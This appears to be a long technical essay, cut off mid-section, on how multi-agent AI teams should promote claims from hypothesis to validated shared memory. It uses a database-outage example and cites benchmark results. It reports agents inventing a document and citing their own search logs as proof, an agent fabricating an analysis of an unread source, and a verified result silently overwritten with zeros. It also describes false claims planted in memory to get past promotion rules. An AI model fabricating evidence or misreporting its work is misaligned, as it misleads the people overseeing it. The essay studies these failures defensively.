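The author shouldn't fill in the "check passed" field. Kozobarich found memories such as "I verified before reporting" that looked settled even when the record behind them was incomplete. The Village's agents once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, they cited their logs, which showed only that they had searched. The evidence field therefore has to link to something that bears on the statement itself.

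Kwon (2026, *Explicit, Not Longer*) tested whether separate fields help doubts survive compression. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with labelled lines for the source and the certainty, and one with the same words in brackets after the claim. A model compressed each version, together with filler notes, to a very low word limit. The same model then judged whether the memory still presented the claim as uncertain, in a separate call that showed it only the compressed memory and the claim to look up.

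| Model and claims | Doubt survived in labelled fields | Doubt survived in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, first 60 claims | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, first 60 claims | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Padding the bracketed version with extra words didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from length. Full sentences that stated the source and certainty did about as well as labels, but a program can much more easily check whether a labeled field is empty. Even with labels, Haiku dropped the doubt, or the whole claim, in about 70% of trials. The store's software should therefore copy the fields unchanged and let models shorten only the statement.

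Labels helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, because one source field then had to hold two accounts. The outage team can avoid this by giving each account its own record and linking the two.

### Moving a claim from guess to knowledge

A record starts as a private note that only its author can read. Once proposed, it enters the hypothesis tier, where the curator can read it immediately and other agents can read it at the next exchange. Only validated claims can justify a restart. The permitted moves are:

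| From | To | Who makes the move | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private note | Proposed | Author | The record has evidence and names a check that it could fail |
| Proposed | Validated | Curator | The claim passes the check |
| Proposed | Withdrawn | Author or curator | The claim fails the check |
| Validated | Disputed | Store software | Another agent submits a contrary claim with its own evidence |
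| Validated | Proposed | Store software | The claim expires |
| Disputed | Validated or withdrawn | Curator | A new check separates the rival claims |

No agent can change a private note directly into a validated record. A withdrawn record stays withdrawn, so an agent with new evidence has to open a new record. Finding the work other agents have already based on a withdrawn claim is a separate task.

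The programming tool CodeClone has stricter rules, according to its *trust and lifecycle* documentation. An agent's claim enters memory as a draft, and only a person can approve, reject or archive it. The software also marks a record as stale when someone changes a file the record describes.

Suppose the log agent's hypothesis goes through all five statuses:

| Time | Status | Event |
|---|---|---|
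| 14:10 | Private note | The log agent suspects an overload |
| 14:12 | Proposed | It submits the claim and names a check: are all the connections in use? |
| 14:16 | Validated | The curator runs the check, and they are |
| 14:25 | Disputed | The database agent measures a normal load, and the software locks the restart tool |
| 14:29 | Withdrawn | The curator finds that most open connections are idle, which fits a leak and rules out an overload |

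The curator ran the check at 14:16, but either an overload or a release that never closes its connections would have passed it. For nine minutes, a false claim gave the repair agent full permission to restart the server. The statuses can't make up for a weak check, so the choice of promotion rule matters a great deal. They did provide an automatic way to withdraw the permission as soon as contrary evidence arrived, but a faulty measurement could also block a necessary repair until the curator deals with it.

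### Rival hypotheses side by side

A status describes one claim, but an investigation has several rival hypotheses at once, each with its own consequences. *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), by Johan de Kleer, describes a method for handling these hypotheses. A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that records why another program reached each of its conclusions. Earlier systems kept one consistent set of conclusions at a time, so comparing two hypotheses meant switching between them. De Kleer's system keeps all the hypotheses at once and tags each conclusion with the assumptions it depends on.

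Take three assumptions from the outage:

- **A:** The database is overloaded by customer traffic.
- **B:** The 13:50 release leaves connections open.
- **C:** The database agent's load measurement is accurate.

De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment. A conclusion's label lists the smallest environments from which it follows. The system builds the labels like this:

1. The conclusion P, "connections will run out again after a restart", follows from A, because the traffic is still there. It also follows from B, because the faulty code is still running. Its label is {A}, {B}.
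2. The conclusion Q, "the load is normal", follows from C. Its label is {C}.
3. The conclusion X, "connections will run out again while the load is normal", needs both P and Q. The system joins each environment of P to each environment of Q, which gives {A, C} and {B, C}.
4. An overloaded database can't have a normal load, so A and C contradict each other. De Kleer calls such a set a nogood. The system removes every environment that contains one, which leaves X with {B, C}.

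In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

label(X) = the smallest sets e ∪ f that contain no nogood, with e from label(P) and f from label(Q)

The label of P is the most useful result for the repair agent. Since P follows from either hypothesis, the team can rule out a restart as a lasting fix without first settling whether A or B is right. The system has also kept A. If the database agent finds at 14:35 that it measured the wrong server, C fails, but everything that follows from A alone is still available.

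The credibility ratings on Hearsay-II's blackboard didn't show what support a conclusion would lose if one assumption failed. De Kleer's labels do, but they may have to track many sets of assumptions, called environments. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so 3 assumptions give 8 and 20 give about a million, although the labels usually need only a small fraction of them.

Language models add another difficulty because software can't see which assumptions a model used. The software could tag each answer with every assumption in the prompt, but the tags would grow until almost everything was marked as depending on everything else. Asking the agent to list its assumptions keeps the tags short, but the agent may miss some. The outage team could use the method only for claims that might trigger a repair, and have the curator check for missing assumptions before promotion.

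### Three systems that separate claims

Du describes memory for scientific agents as a ledger of hypotheses with confidence levels that change as data arrives, and finds that most current systems maintain such a ledger poorly or not at all. Three designs go further, each dividing memory differently. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) separates memory by how far it may influence the agents. *SciMARS* (Wu and Liu, 2026) separates it by type of record. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) separates it by who needs it and for how long.

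| System | Divisions | How a claim gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Canonical memory, archive-only memory, and memory that may go into prompts | A read-only verifier checks a claim that a task is complete |
| Wu and Liu | Observations, interpretations, findings, hypotheses, plans and open questions | The software checks a record's format and sources, but not its truth |
| Cuadros and colleagues | One agent's memory, shared institutional memory, archive, and current project notes | In the system they describe, a human operator ratifies it |

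Nguyen and Tran keep hypotheses and exploratory notes in a "research context", separate from the "working context" of facts that may affect whether a task counts as complete. Raw logs and unreviewed notes stay in the archive, and the software never pastes them directly into a prompt. An agent that claims to have finished a task must submit evidence, including a list of what is missing. The verifier accepts the claim only if 11 conditions hold, and rejects it if there is any doubt. But 1,784 of the 1,801 verification events they report came from synthetic tests or other non-production activity. The data show that the design leaves a record people can inspect, but Nguyen and Tran don't claim that it produces more correct work.

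In SciMARS, a system for teams of agents working on scientific problems, agents can link a new interpretation to an observation but can't overwrite the observation. In the outage, the database load at 14:25 would be an observation and "overloaded" an interpretation of it. Links can mark that one record supports, contradicts or depends on another. With GPT-6 Astra, the basic team succeeded in 8 of 18 attempts at experimental-design problems, and adding shared memory raised this to 9. Letting the system also revise the agents' instructions, handovers and use of memory raised it to 12. Wu and Liu didn't compare teams with and without separate record types, so these results don't show whether the separation helped.

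Cuadros and colleagues keep rejected and superseded claims where agents can inspect them, so that agents can learn from failed claims too. Their evidence is one running system with 12 event records, 10 of them ratified. Before the rules existed, three false entries had remained in a memory file until an audit found them. After the rules took effect, an agent still made up an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator responded by adding a shared rule that agents should abstain instead of inventing an answer. Cuadros and colleagues had no comparison system and present the case only as an illustration.

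### What "validated" can mean

The same word can stand for very different amounts of assurance, depending on what did the checking.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the formal assumptions | Whether those assumptions describe the real system |
| Test suite | The program gave the required results on the tests | Other inputs, and whether the tests ask for the right thing |
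| Measurement | The value at one moment | Its cause, and whether it still holds |
| Judgement | A reviewer found the evidence convincing | Whether another reviewer would agree |

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, but it covers only what was proved. For example, Khan proved that a merge rule keeps every to-do item, but the proof didn't cover the component that clashed with the repair.

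SciMARS gives an example of a check that was too weak. One team had to count cells in microscope images and save ten predictions. The programming agent produced ten plausible numbers, and the verifier approved them. The agent that prepared the final version then rewrote the code that located the images, and the new code replaced all ten predictions with zeros. The program ran without an error and the file had the right format, but the average error was 78, above the official limit of 30. The verifier had approved an earlier version, and the format check didn't detect that the zeros weren't real counts. A validated record should therefore identify the exact version that passed, for example by its hash, and lose its validated status if that version changes.

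Cuadros and colleagues recommend automatic checks for qualities that a test can measure, and human judgement for qualities such as coherence and honesty. A single outage can require both. A program can establish that the load was normal at 14:25. It can also test whether the release caused the outage by rolling it back on one server and checking whether that server's connections still run out. But if the release also fixed a security flaw, no test can settle whether the company should reintroduce the flaw to restore checkout. The record should show how each claim was checked, such as "measured at 14:25" or "judged by the engineer", so that readers don't mistake one kind of check for another.

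### A label or a separate store

The simplest approach would be to keep everything in one store and label the unproven claims. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, the summary of a conference talk from the software company Arcade.dev, Argha reports that such a label can help. The software added a warning before stored text, saying that another agent had written it and that it might be out of date. In controlled tests, this cut one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

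The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*, a blog post about the talk, calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". By the reported figures, a third of cases still went wrong. Neither account names the models, gives the number of trials or defines contamination, so the figures can't be used to predict what a warning would do in another system.

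In Kwon's experiments on access requests, the agent's memory contained a false claim that Alice had a high level of clearance, either stated plainly or accompanied by a note that nobody had verified it. In separate runs where the memory was correct, Kwon counted how often the note made the agent refer a request to someone else when it should have decided the request itself.

| Model | Wrong grants, plain statement | Wrong grants, "unverified" note | Needless referrals, "unverified" note |
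|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label had no effect on two of the models. For the other three, it prevented some mistakes but also blocked correct decisions. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrong grants, but only because the agents referred every request, including those where the memory was correct.

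Tentative wording worked better than a label attached to a confident sentence. With "Alice is *probably* an admin", the two Claude models granted no requests and the other three granted 24 to 40%, compared with 81% for the plain statement. But "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. When Kwon told the fact-extracting model to keep the speaker's doubts, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%. These were small, constructed tests, and some of the models are old. A newer model, GPT-5.4, discounted even hearsay almost completely.

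The main question is whether a model or ordinary code acts on a claim's status. If the store's software filters out unproven claims before they reach the repair agent, and the restart tool checks the status of every claim behind a request, a label in a single store can do the same job as a second store. A second store with its own access key adds a backup in case the filter fails, as MemClaw's did. But the team then has to maintain links between the stores so that a dispute in one also appears in the other.

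For the outage team, separate stores for hypotheses and validated knowledge seem worthwhile because the repair agent can take down a server. That agent would have access only to the validated store. The investigators could read both, and unproven claims would be worded tentatively, such as "The log agent suspects an overload but has not measured the load".

### What the separation costs

Some useful hunches stay in an agent's private notes. At 14:15, for example, the release agent may suspect the 13:50 release without evidence that would pass a check. If it doesn't share the suspicion, the database agent has no reason to look at which program opened the idle connections. Nguyen and Tran vary what an agent receives according to its role. The agent that diagnoses difficult problems receives assumptions and open questions, while the agent that makes changes receives its objective and exact scope.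 The outage team could similarly let the release agent share a question with the investigators, such as "Does the new code close its connections?", before it has a claim to propose. Someone also has to read the hypothesis tier. The Village's agents wrote long handover notes and lists of lessons that later agents seldom opened.

Validated labels go out of date as well. A normal load at 14:25 is weak evidence of the load at 14:50, so a measurement needs a short time limit. A diagnosis should expire when something relevant happens, such as a restart or a new release. Shorter limits make the curator repeat checks more often, but longer ones let old claims carry as much authority as new ones.

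Validation can also make agents too trusting. In Kwon's tests, agents believed a false claim just as readily when its text said that the IT department had verified it or that it came from the "system of record". The software must therefore take a claim's status only from the status field and ignore any such assurance in the claim's text. A mistake by the curator is harder to guard against, because the status field is then wrong.

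Adding a second source helped more than any label. When Kwon let three of the models compare the false memory with an official staff directory, they decided every request correctly. The directory was always right, which a real second source may not be. Before a restart, the repair agent should get a fresh load reading from the monitoring system, even if there is already a validated claim that the database is overloaded.

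## Choosing the rule that promotes a claim to shared knowledge

The curator validated the overload claim at 14:16 based on one weak check. Requiring several agents to agree before promoting a claim is not necessarily safer. Agents that share memory and sources often agree because they have all repeated the same thing.

For example, at 14:12 an employee in customer support posts on the company's public status page that the database is overloaded. Three agents pick this up, and the database agent later measures the load:

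| Entry in the store | What the agent relied on | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Network agent, 14:13: "The database is overloaded" | The status page | Status page |
| Metrics agent, 14:15: "Database overload" | A saved copy of the status page | Status page |
| Release agent, 14:17: "Several reports confirm a database overload" | The other two agents' entries | Status page |
| Database agent, 14:25: "The load is normal" | Its own measurement | The measurement |

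A vote that counts entries favours the overload by three to one. Lineage collapse merges entries that go back to the same source, and gives a different count:

| What the rule counts | Overloaded | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, before the collapse | 3 | 1 |
| Original sources, after the collapse | 1 | 1 |

*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the first result a false majority. The majority can grow, because a team may write the winning conclusion back to memory, where it counts as further evidence. The paper adds that similarity searches tend to return related entries together and miss the independent one that would settle the question. The system it describes can therefore search again in different words, or trace an entry back to its source, before it decides.

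### Counting sources instead of entries

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a definition of independence that software can check. They draw a graph with an arrow from each item to every entry that someone derived from it. The roots of an entry are the original sources at the start of its chain. If Rᵤ and Rᵥ are the roots of entries u and v, the two are independent only if

Rᵤ ≠ ∅, Rᵥ ≠ ∅ and Rᵤ ∩ Rᵥ = ∅

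Under the first two conditions, an entry with no recorded source can't count as independent support, although it would pass Rezazadeh and colleagues' access rule.

The graph is hard to build, however. A log records what an agent read before it wrote a claim, but not which of those entries it used. When Li and colleagues told agents to declare any shared entry behind a claim, Qwen agents declared none for any of 78 claims. A language model can also sort the sources, and *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for tracing each cited source to the interview, measurement or dataset behind it. Under that prompt, a summary of other reports counts as part of whatever it summarises, so the release agent's "several reports" would not count as a separate source.

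The text of the reports alone can't settle the question. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that two identical reports may be an original and its copy or two separate observations, and that the right conclusion differs between the cases. Bara also had agents write reports from a single document and combined the results as if each report were new evidence. The combined estimate's uncertainty range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range shrank even though the extra reports added no information.

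Collapsing a group to one vote can also go too far. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (they err separately) | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 |

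Three agents that repeat the status page provide only as much evidence as one report. They may provide somewhat more if each queries the same monitoring system at a different moment, because a momentary glitch would affect only one of them. Shao and colleagues also told models to count each source once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases, and their estimates were further from the correct probability than without it.

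Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. Nine models from seven companies had a φ of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they count as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to 21 judge configurations and gets about 2.6 votes. Six outage agents with a φ of 0.39 would count as about two.

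### Six promotion rules

The Correlated Promotion Benchmark (Li and colleagues, September 2026) compares promotion rules most directly. The table lists six of its rules and applies each to the status-page claim at 14:20, before the database agent has measured the load.

| Rule | Procedure | Would it promote the overload claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | Promote every claim | Yes |
| Majority vote | Promote if a cited source supports the claim and nothing contradicts it. Hold it back if contradictions outnumber supports. Otherwise, ask for more evidence | Yes |
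| Independent-source vote | Merge sources with nearly the same wording, then promote if at least two groups support the claim | Only if rewording hides the copying |
| Source-type gate | Promote if a recent source of an authoritative type supports the claim and nothing contradicts it | Yes, if the status page counts as authoritative |
| Language-model judge | Show a model the claim, its sources and the shared entries, and let it promote, hold back, ask for evidence or abstain | Depends on the model |
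| Consistency check | Compare the claim with its sources and the five most similar shared entries, and promote if every comparison passes | Probably, since the status page supports it |

The majority vote here counts cited sources rather than agents, because a live claim arrives from one agent at a time. The consistency check comes from A-MemGuard, a defence against planted memories. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that related memories support and treats disagreement as a warning sign. In the outage, the check would find no disagreement before 14:25, because every agent that had written about the database had relied on the same page.

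### Sending correlated support to a reviewer

A promotion rule can also pass doubtful cases to a person. GovMem, which Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, describe, works in four steps:

1. Gather similar observations into one candidate claim and keep the record of where each came from.
2. Group the observations that share a prompt, tool, earlier event or piece of context, and count each group instead of each observation.
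3. Search for counterevidence, and check that the claim applies as widely as it says.
4. Promote the claim, reject it or send it for review.

Qi and colleagues tested GovMem on 120 candidate claims from their own project's records, which people had labelled as safe or unsafe to promote. They compared it with a GPT-5.5 judge, a rule that checks sources and scope but not copying, and a simpler rule that sends every claim with correlated support to a reviewer.

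| Rule | Claims sent to a reviewer | Safe claims promoted automatically | Unsafe share of promoted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and scope | 4.2% | 98.5% | 37.1% |
| GovMem | 69.2% | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| Review all correlated support | 49.2% | 88.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 37.5% | 97.0% | 9.7% |

The simpler rule was about as safe as GovMem, promoted nearly twice as many of the safe claims, and sent fewer claims to a reviewer. GovMem's extra steps may still be worthwhile for a team that needs a record of the counterevidence. Either rule would send the outage team's curator so many claims that the curator's queue could become the bottleneck.

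A harder test used 133 claims that Qi and colleagues had picked from the logs of programming agents because a mistake about them would matter. Human reviewers judged none of them safe to promote automatically. Eleven had passed an automatic verification check, but the supposed proof was often standard output from a testing program, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging. Before discussing the claims, the reviewers gave the same label to only 59% of them, although most disagreements were about whether to reject a claim or review it further.

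### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

GovMem's evaluation does not measure what happens after a team promotes a false claim. Qi and colleagues prepared such a test but have not run it. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark does measure this. In each run, six agents work for six rounds with a shared store:

1. Some agents receive short source documents. In one scenario, one agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, and another reads that the board has appointed Maro Dain.
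2. The agents read the shared store and propose one-sentence claims, with the sources behind them.
3. The promotion rule decides on each claim. If it promotes one, every agent can read it from the next round on.
4. In the last round, another model, called the consumer, answers a question about the topic. It sees only the shared store and must answer "unknown" if the store doesn't help.

Li and colleagues invented every scenario, so they could decide in advance which claims were true and which sources were copies. In some scenarios, several agents could repeat the same source. In others, two sources conflicted until a third, authoritative source confirmed the true version two rounds later. In still others, an agent needed an earlier fact to understand a later document. In the last group, one agent received two sources at once, and the second was either a copy of the first or an independent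 report. The team ran 100 such configurations with each of four models, using the same model for the agents, the consumer and the judge.

The table shows the percentage of false claims that each rule promoted, followed by the percentage of true ones.

| Rule | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
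| Majority vote | 100 / 96.4 | 64.9 / 45.9 | 10.8 / 10.0 | 67.2 / 52.9 |
| Independent-source vote | 30.6 / 12.7 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 25.0 / 10.8 |
| Source-type gate | 16.1 / 48.1 | 14.5 / 46.3 | 13.7 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 34.8 |
| Language-model judge | 100 / 100 | 98.8 / 97.5 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 47.3 / 43.5 |

A useful rule should promote a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. Only the source-type gate did so, and with Llama it promoted true and false claims at almost the same rate. The independent-source vote promoted false claims at more than twice the rate of true ones. Many true claims had only one source, while some false claims had a reworded copy that looked like a second source.

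GovMem's simpler rule made the same decisions as the independent-source vote with the three smaller models. With Claude, it promoted 33.3% of false claims and 10.8% of true ones. The benchmark has no human reviewer to recover the good claims that the rule sets aside, so this result is only weak evidence of how the rule would perform with a reviewer.

The percentages can mislead when agents repeat the same claim. Under "share everything", Llama agents proposed 7.35 false claims per configuration and Qwen agents proposed 0.62. The majority vote rejected nine in ten of Llama's false claims, but the number of reads exposed to a false entry fell by only 2%, because one promoted copy of a false claim exposes the same readers as ten copies. The consumer's answers are therefore a better measure of each rule's effect. The ranges cover the four models, and the last column counts only scenarios in which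 a true answer existed.

| Rule | Consumer gave the false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promote nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Share everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Independent-source vote | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Language-model judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Consistency check | 33–48% | 62–67% |

The source-type gate cut false answers to between 6 and 9% and kept most of the true ones. It led to the true answer in 90% of the scenarios with conflicting sources and 90% of those with repeated sources, but in none of those where an agent had to combine an earlier fact with a later document. The gate works where an authoritative source exists and is correctly labeled.

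The consistency check filtered out almost no false claims, because each came with a source that supported it. With Claude agents, it held back about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones. Removing duplicates didn't help either. When mem0 was the store, it merged 86% of Llama's promoted claims into existing entries but still held a false entry in 60% of configurations, compared with 63% for the ordinary store.

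A second part of the benchmark tested the rules on 400 fixed cases, in which a supported claim deserved promotion if it had at least two independent sources. As a judge, Claude Opus 5 wrongly promoted 7.7% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23 to 29% for the smaller models. But it matched the correct decision in only 41% of cases and kept more than half of all claims private, so it was not better overall at telling good claims from bad. Two simple statistical classifiers trained on the same information matched the correct decision in about 65% of cases, against 37% for the best hand-written rule. The rules therefore leave useful information unused, but these classifiers need all of a case's evidence at once and could not run in the live teams.

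### From a false entry to a false answer

When the store held one false entry on a subject and no true one, the consumer repeated the false entry in 97 to 99% of tests, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 did this about as often as the much smaller models. But the instructions allowed the consumer to use only the store, so the result doesn't predict how an agent with its own tools would behave.

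A competing true entry helped a lot. With one false and one true entry in the store, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests. It often hedged by giving both answers, and the models differed widely in how often the false one appeared at all:

| Model | False answer given, alone or with the true one |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |

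The protection was weaker when three or more false entries accompanied a single true one. The consumer gave only the false answer in 42% of these tests, though there were only 24 of them. All the tests with both true and false entries came from the scenarios in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so nobody has measured whether an ordinary correction would protect as well.

A rule that blocks false claims by blocking most true ones may also block the entry that would have corrected the next mistake. This is another reason for the outage store to link disputed claims.

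### Three ways past the rules

The scenarios with two sources show how a rule can promote a false claim. The second source was an exact copy of the first, a reworded copy, or an independent report with an authoritative label. The table shows how often each rule promoted the claim, as a percentage of configurations, first when the claim was false and then when it was true. "Perfect knowledge of copying" is the independent-source vote with the correct lineage supplied by the researchers, information no real system would have.

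| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Independent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-source vote | 0 / 0 | 72 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Source-type gate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |
| Language-model judge | 55 / 50 | 57 / 55 | 80 / 93 |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 90 |

Some cells cover four models and others only two, with ten configurations for each, so small differences mean little.

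**Rewording** defeated the independent-source vote, which recognises copies by their wording. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found the same weakness in news articles. Their similarity detector matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. They had more success comparing the names, numbers and other specific details in two reports:

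N = details in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all details in the later report

The test classified the later report as a copy if N was below 0.4. It caught 91% of the rewrites by one model, phi4, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source as another article, because journalists usually add details of their own. The test would also flag any short note without names or figures, so an outage agent should include the value and time of a measurement instead of writing only "load normal".

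**An authoritative label** got a false claim past the source-type gate. When a reworded copy of the claim carried the label "web text", the gate blocked it and the consumer never repeated it. When the same copy carried the label of an official register, the consumer repeated it in 70% of configurations. The company's status page could easily get such a label because the company publishes it. The software should therefore base the label on how the information was produced, such as "reading from the monitoring system" or "statement by staff", and no agent should be able to set the label.

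**False claims with independent support** passed every rule in the table most of the time. Even with perfect information about which reports were copies, the vote promoted 95% of the false claims that had a separate second report. It also rejected every true claim whose second source was a copy. Information about copying shows how much separate support a claim has, but not whether that support is right. In the outage, the connection errors reported by the log agent and the drop in errors after the 14:20 restart are separate observations, and both seem to confirm that the database is at fault.

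### What a judge does with copies

A language model that sees all the reports may fail to discount the copies. Metales and colleagues tested four models on invented claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only by the reports. Llama 3.2 believed 6% of the false claims after a single report and 71% after three outlets each gave an identical report. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed 93% after a single report.

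They then added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one story. This had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, which still accepted 74% and 82% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% to accepting none, but it also rejected all the true claims when given the same note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false, rather than as information that the reports shared one source. All four models are fairly old or small, and newer ones may do better.

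Models can recognize that evidence shares an origin without taking this into account when they weigh it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that can tell that two medical reports come from the same trial but still count the second as independent confirmation. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a news feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the decision was made by majority vote or by a judge with access to the original material.

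Removing copies before the judge sees them works better than telling it to ignore them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues grouped the copies they could detect and showed the judge only the earliest report in each group. Judges then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims, and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. The researchers later planted false claims in real articles and used both detectors together. With phi4 as the judge, acceptance fell from at least 57% to 9% for copied claims and 14% for reworded ones, but only to 34% when the rewrites contained invented details.

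For the outage, the store's software would remove the entries from the metrics and release agents and show the judge the status page once, with the names of the agents that repeated it. A judge that already believes a single report gains little from this, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

### Where the false claims came from

Limiting what agents can read seems to keep few false claims out of the shared store, at least in small teams that share everything. When Li and colleagues switched off agents' reading of the store, this removed much of the repetition but hardly any of the false claims. Most of the false claims came from the agents' original sources rather than from agents reading and repeating what was in the store.

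Runs with Claude agents averaged 0.5 false claims whether or not the agents could read the store. Without read access, the number of claims that agents said they had based on a shared entry fell from 189 to zero. With Qwen agents, 33 false claims entered the store whether or not the agents could read it. The consumer gave slightly fewer false answers without shared reading (23% instead of 27% with Claude, and 25% instead of 30% with Qwen), but these differences are only two or three configurations out of 60.

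The run used the "share everything" rule, which promotes every claim, so repetition can't affect promotion. Repetition could do more harm under a rule that counts support, but Li and colleagues did not test that combination. For the outage team, the result means partitions can't replace a check on what first enters the store. Partitions keep the investigators' opinions independent, but a wrong status page can still mislead an agent that reads nothing else.

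### Choosing by the cost of each mistake

Every rule trades false claims against missing ones, so the choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let W be the share of questions that readers answer falsely under a rule, and R the share that they answer correctly. If a false answer costs C_F and a missing correct answer costs C_M, the expected cost per question is roughly

cost = W × C_F + (1 − R) × C_M

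With Claude Opus 5, the benchmark gives W = 0.44 and R = 0.73 when the team shares everything, and W = 0.06 and R = 0.60 when it uses the source-type gate. Both values are zero when the team promotes nothing. The table sets C_M to 1.

| Cost of a false answer | Share everything | Source-type gate | Promote nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 9.07 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

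Sharing everything does the least harm when a false answer is less than about a third as harmful as a missing one. When a false answer is more than ten times as harmful, it is best to promote nothing and have each reader find out for itself. In between, the source-type gate does the least harm. The judge and the independent-source vote are never the best choice with these figures, because both gave more false answers and fewer correct ones than the gate. The thresholds are rough, since Li and colleagues measured W on all the scenarios and R only on those with a true answer. They also depend on source labels being as reliable as they were in most of the benchmark.

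A team therefore doesn't need one rule for everything. The outage team could choose according to what a claim will be used for:

- **Ideas for what to check next.** A false lead wastes a few minutes, while a missing one could leave the 13:50 release unexamined. The investigators can share all of these in the hypothesis tier.
- **Findings that go into the diagnosis.** The source-type gate suits these, with labels that the software assigns. If no source has a reliable label, a judge can decide after the software has merged the copies.
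- **Lessons to keep for future outages.** There is no hurry, and an error could mislead many later teams. A person can review every claim with correlated support, as GovMem's simpler rule requires.
- **Reasons for a restart.** A false claim can take the whole shop offline, so neither agreement nor an official label should be enough.

For restarts, the team can promote claims based on how they were confirmed rather than how many sources report them. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes promoting a claim at once if the agent's environment has directly confirmed it, and keeping anything more general pending until later experience supports it. "The database load was normal at 14:25" would be promoted immediately with the measurement attached, even though only one agent reported it. "The database is causing the checkout errors" would stay pending however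 many agents repeated the status page.

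## Tracing and withdrawing a false claim

Any promotion rule that lets useful claims through will also let some false ones through, so a team needs a way to withdraw claims. At 14:29, when the curator withdraws the claim that the database is overloaded, it has been in the validated store for 13 minutes. By then a program may have copied it into a summary, other agents may have drawn conclusions from it, and the repair agent may have restarted a server because of it. Deleting the entry would undo none of this, and would remove the starting point for tracing what the claim affected.

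*Always-On Agents* describes the same difficulty in getting an agent to forget a fact at a user's request. The fact may also exist in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, saved prompts and learned procedures, and each copy must be handled separately.

### Five entries from the outage

Suppose the store holds these entries when the curator withdraws the first one:

| Entry | Author and time | What it rests on |
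|---|---|---|
| 1. "The database is overloaded" | Log agent, 14:12 | The error log |
| 2. "Cause found: overloaded database" | Summary program, 14:18 | Entry 1 |
| 3. "The network is not causing the errors" | Network agent, 14:19 | Entry 1, or the network agent's own test at 14:24 |
| 4. Database server restarted | Repair agent, 14:20 | Entry 2 |
| 5. "The restart fixed the fault" | Metrics agent, 14:22 | Entry 1, entry 4 and the error rate, all together |

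The network agent first reasoned that an overloaded database explained the errors, so the network couldn't be at fault. Five minutes later it tested the network and added the result as a second reason.

The team can withdraw entry 1 as follows:

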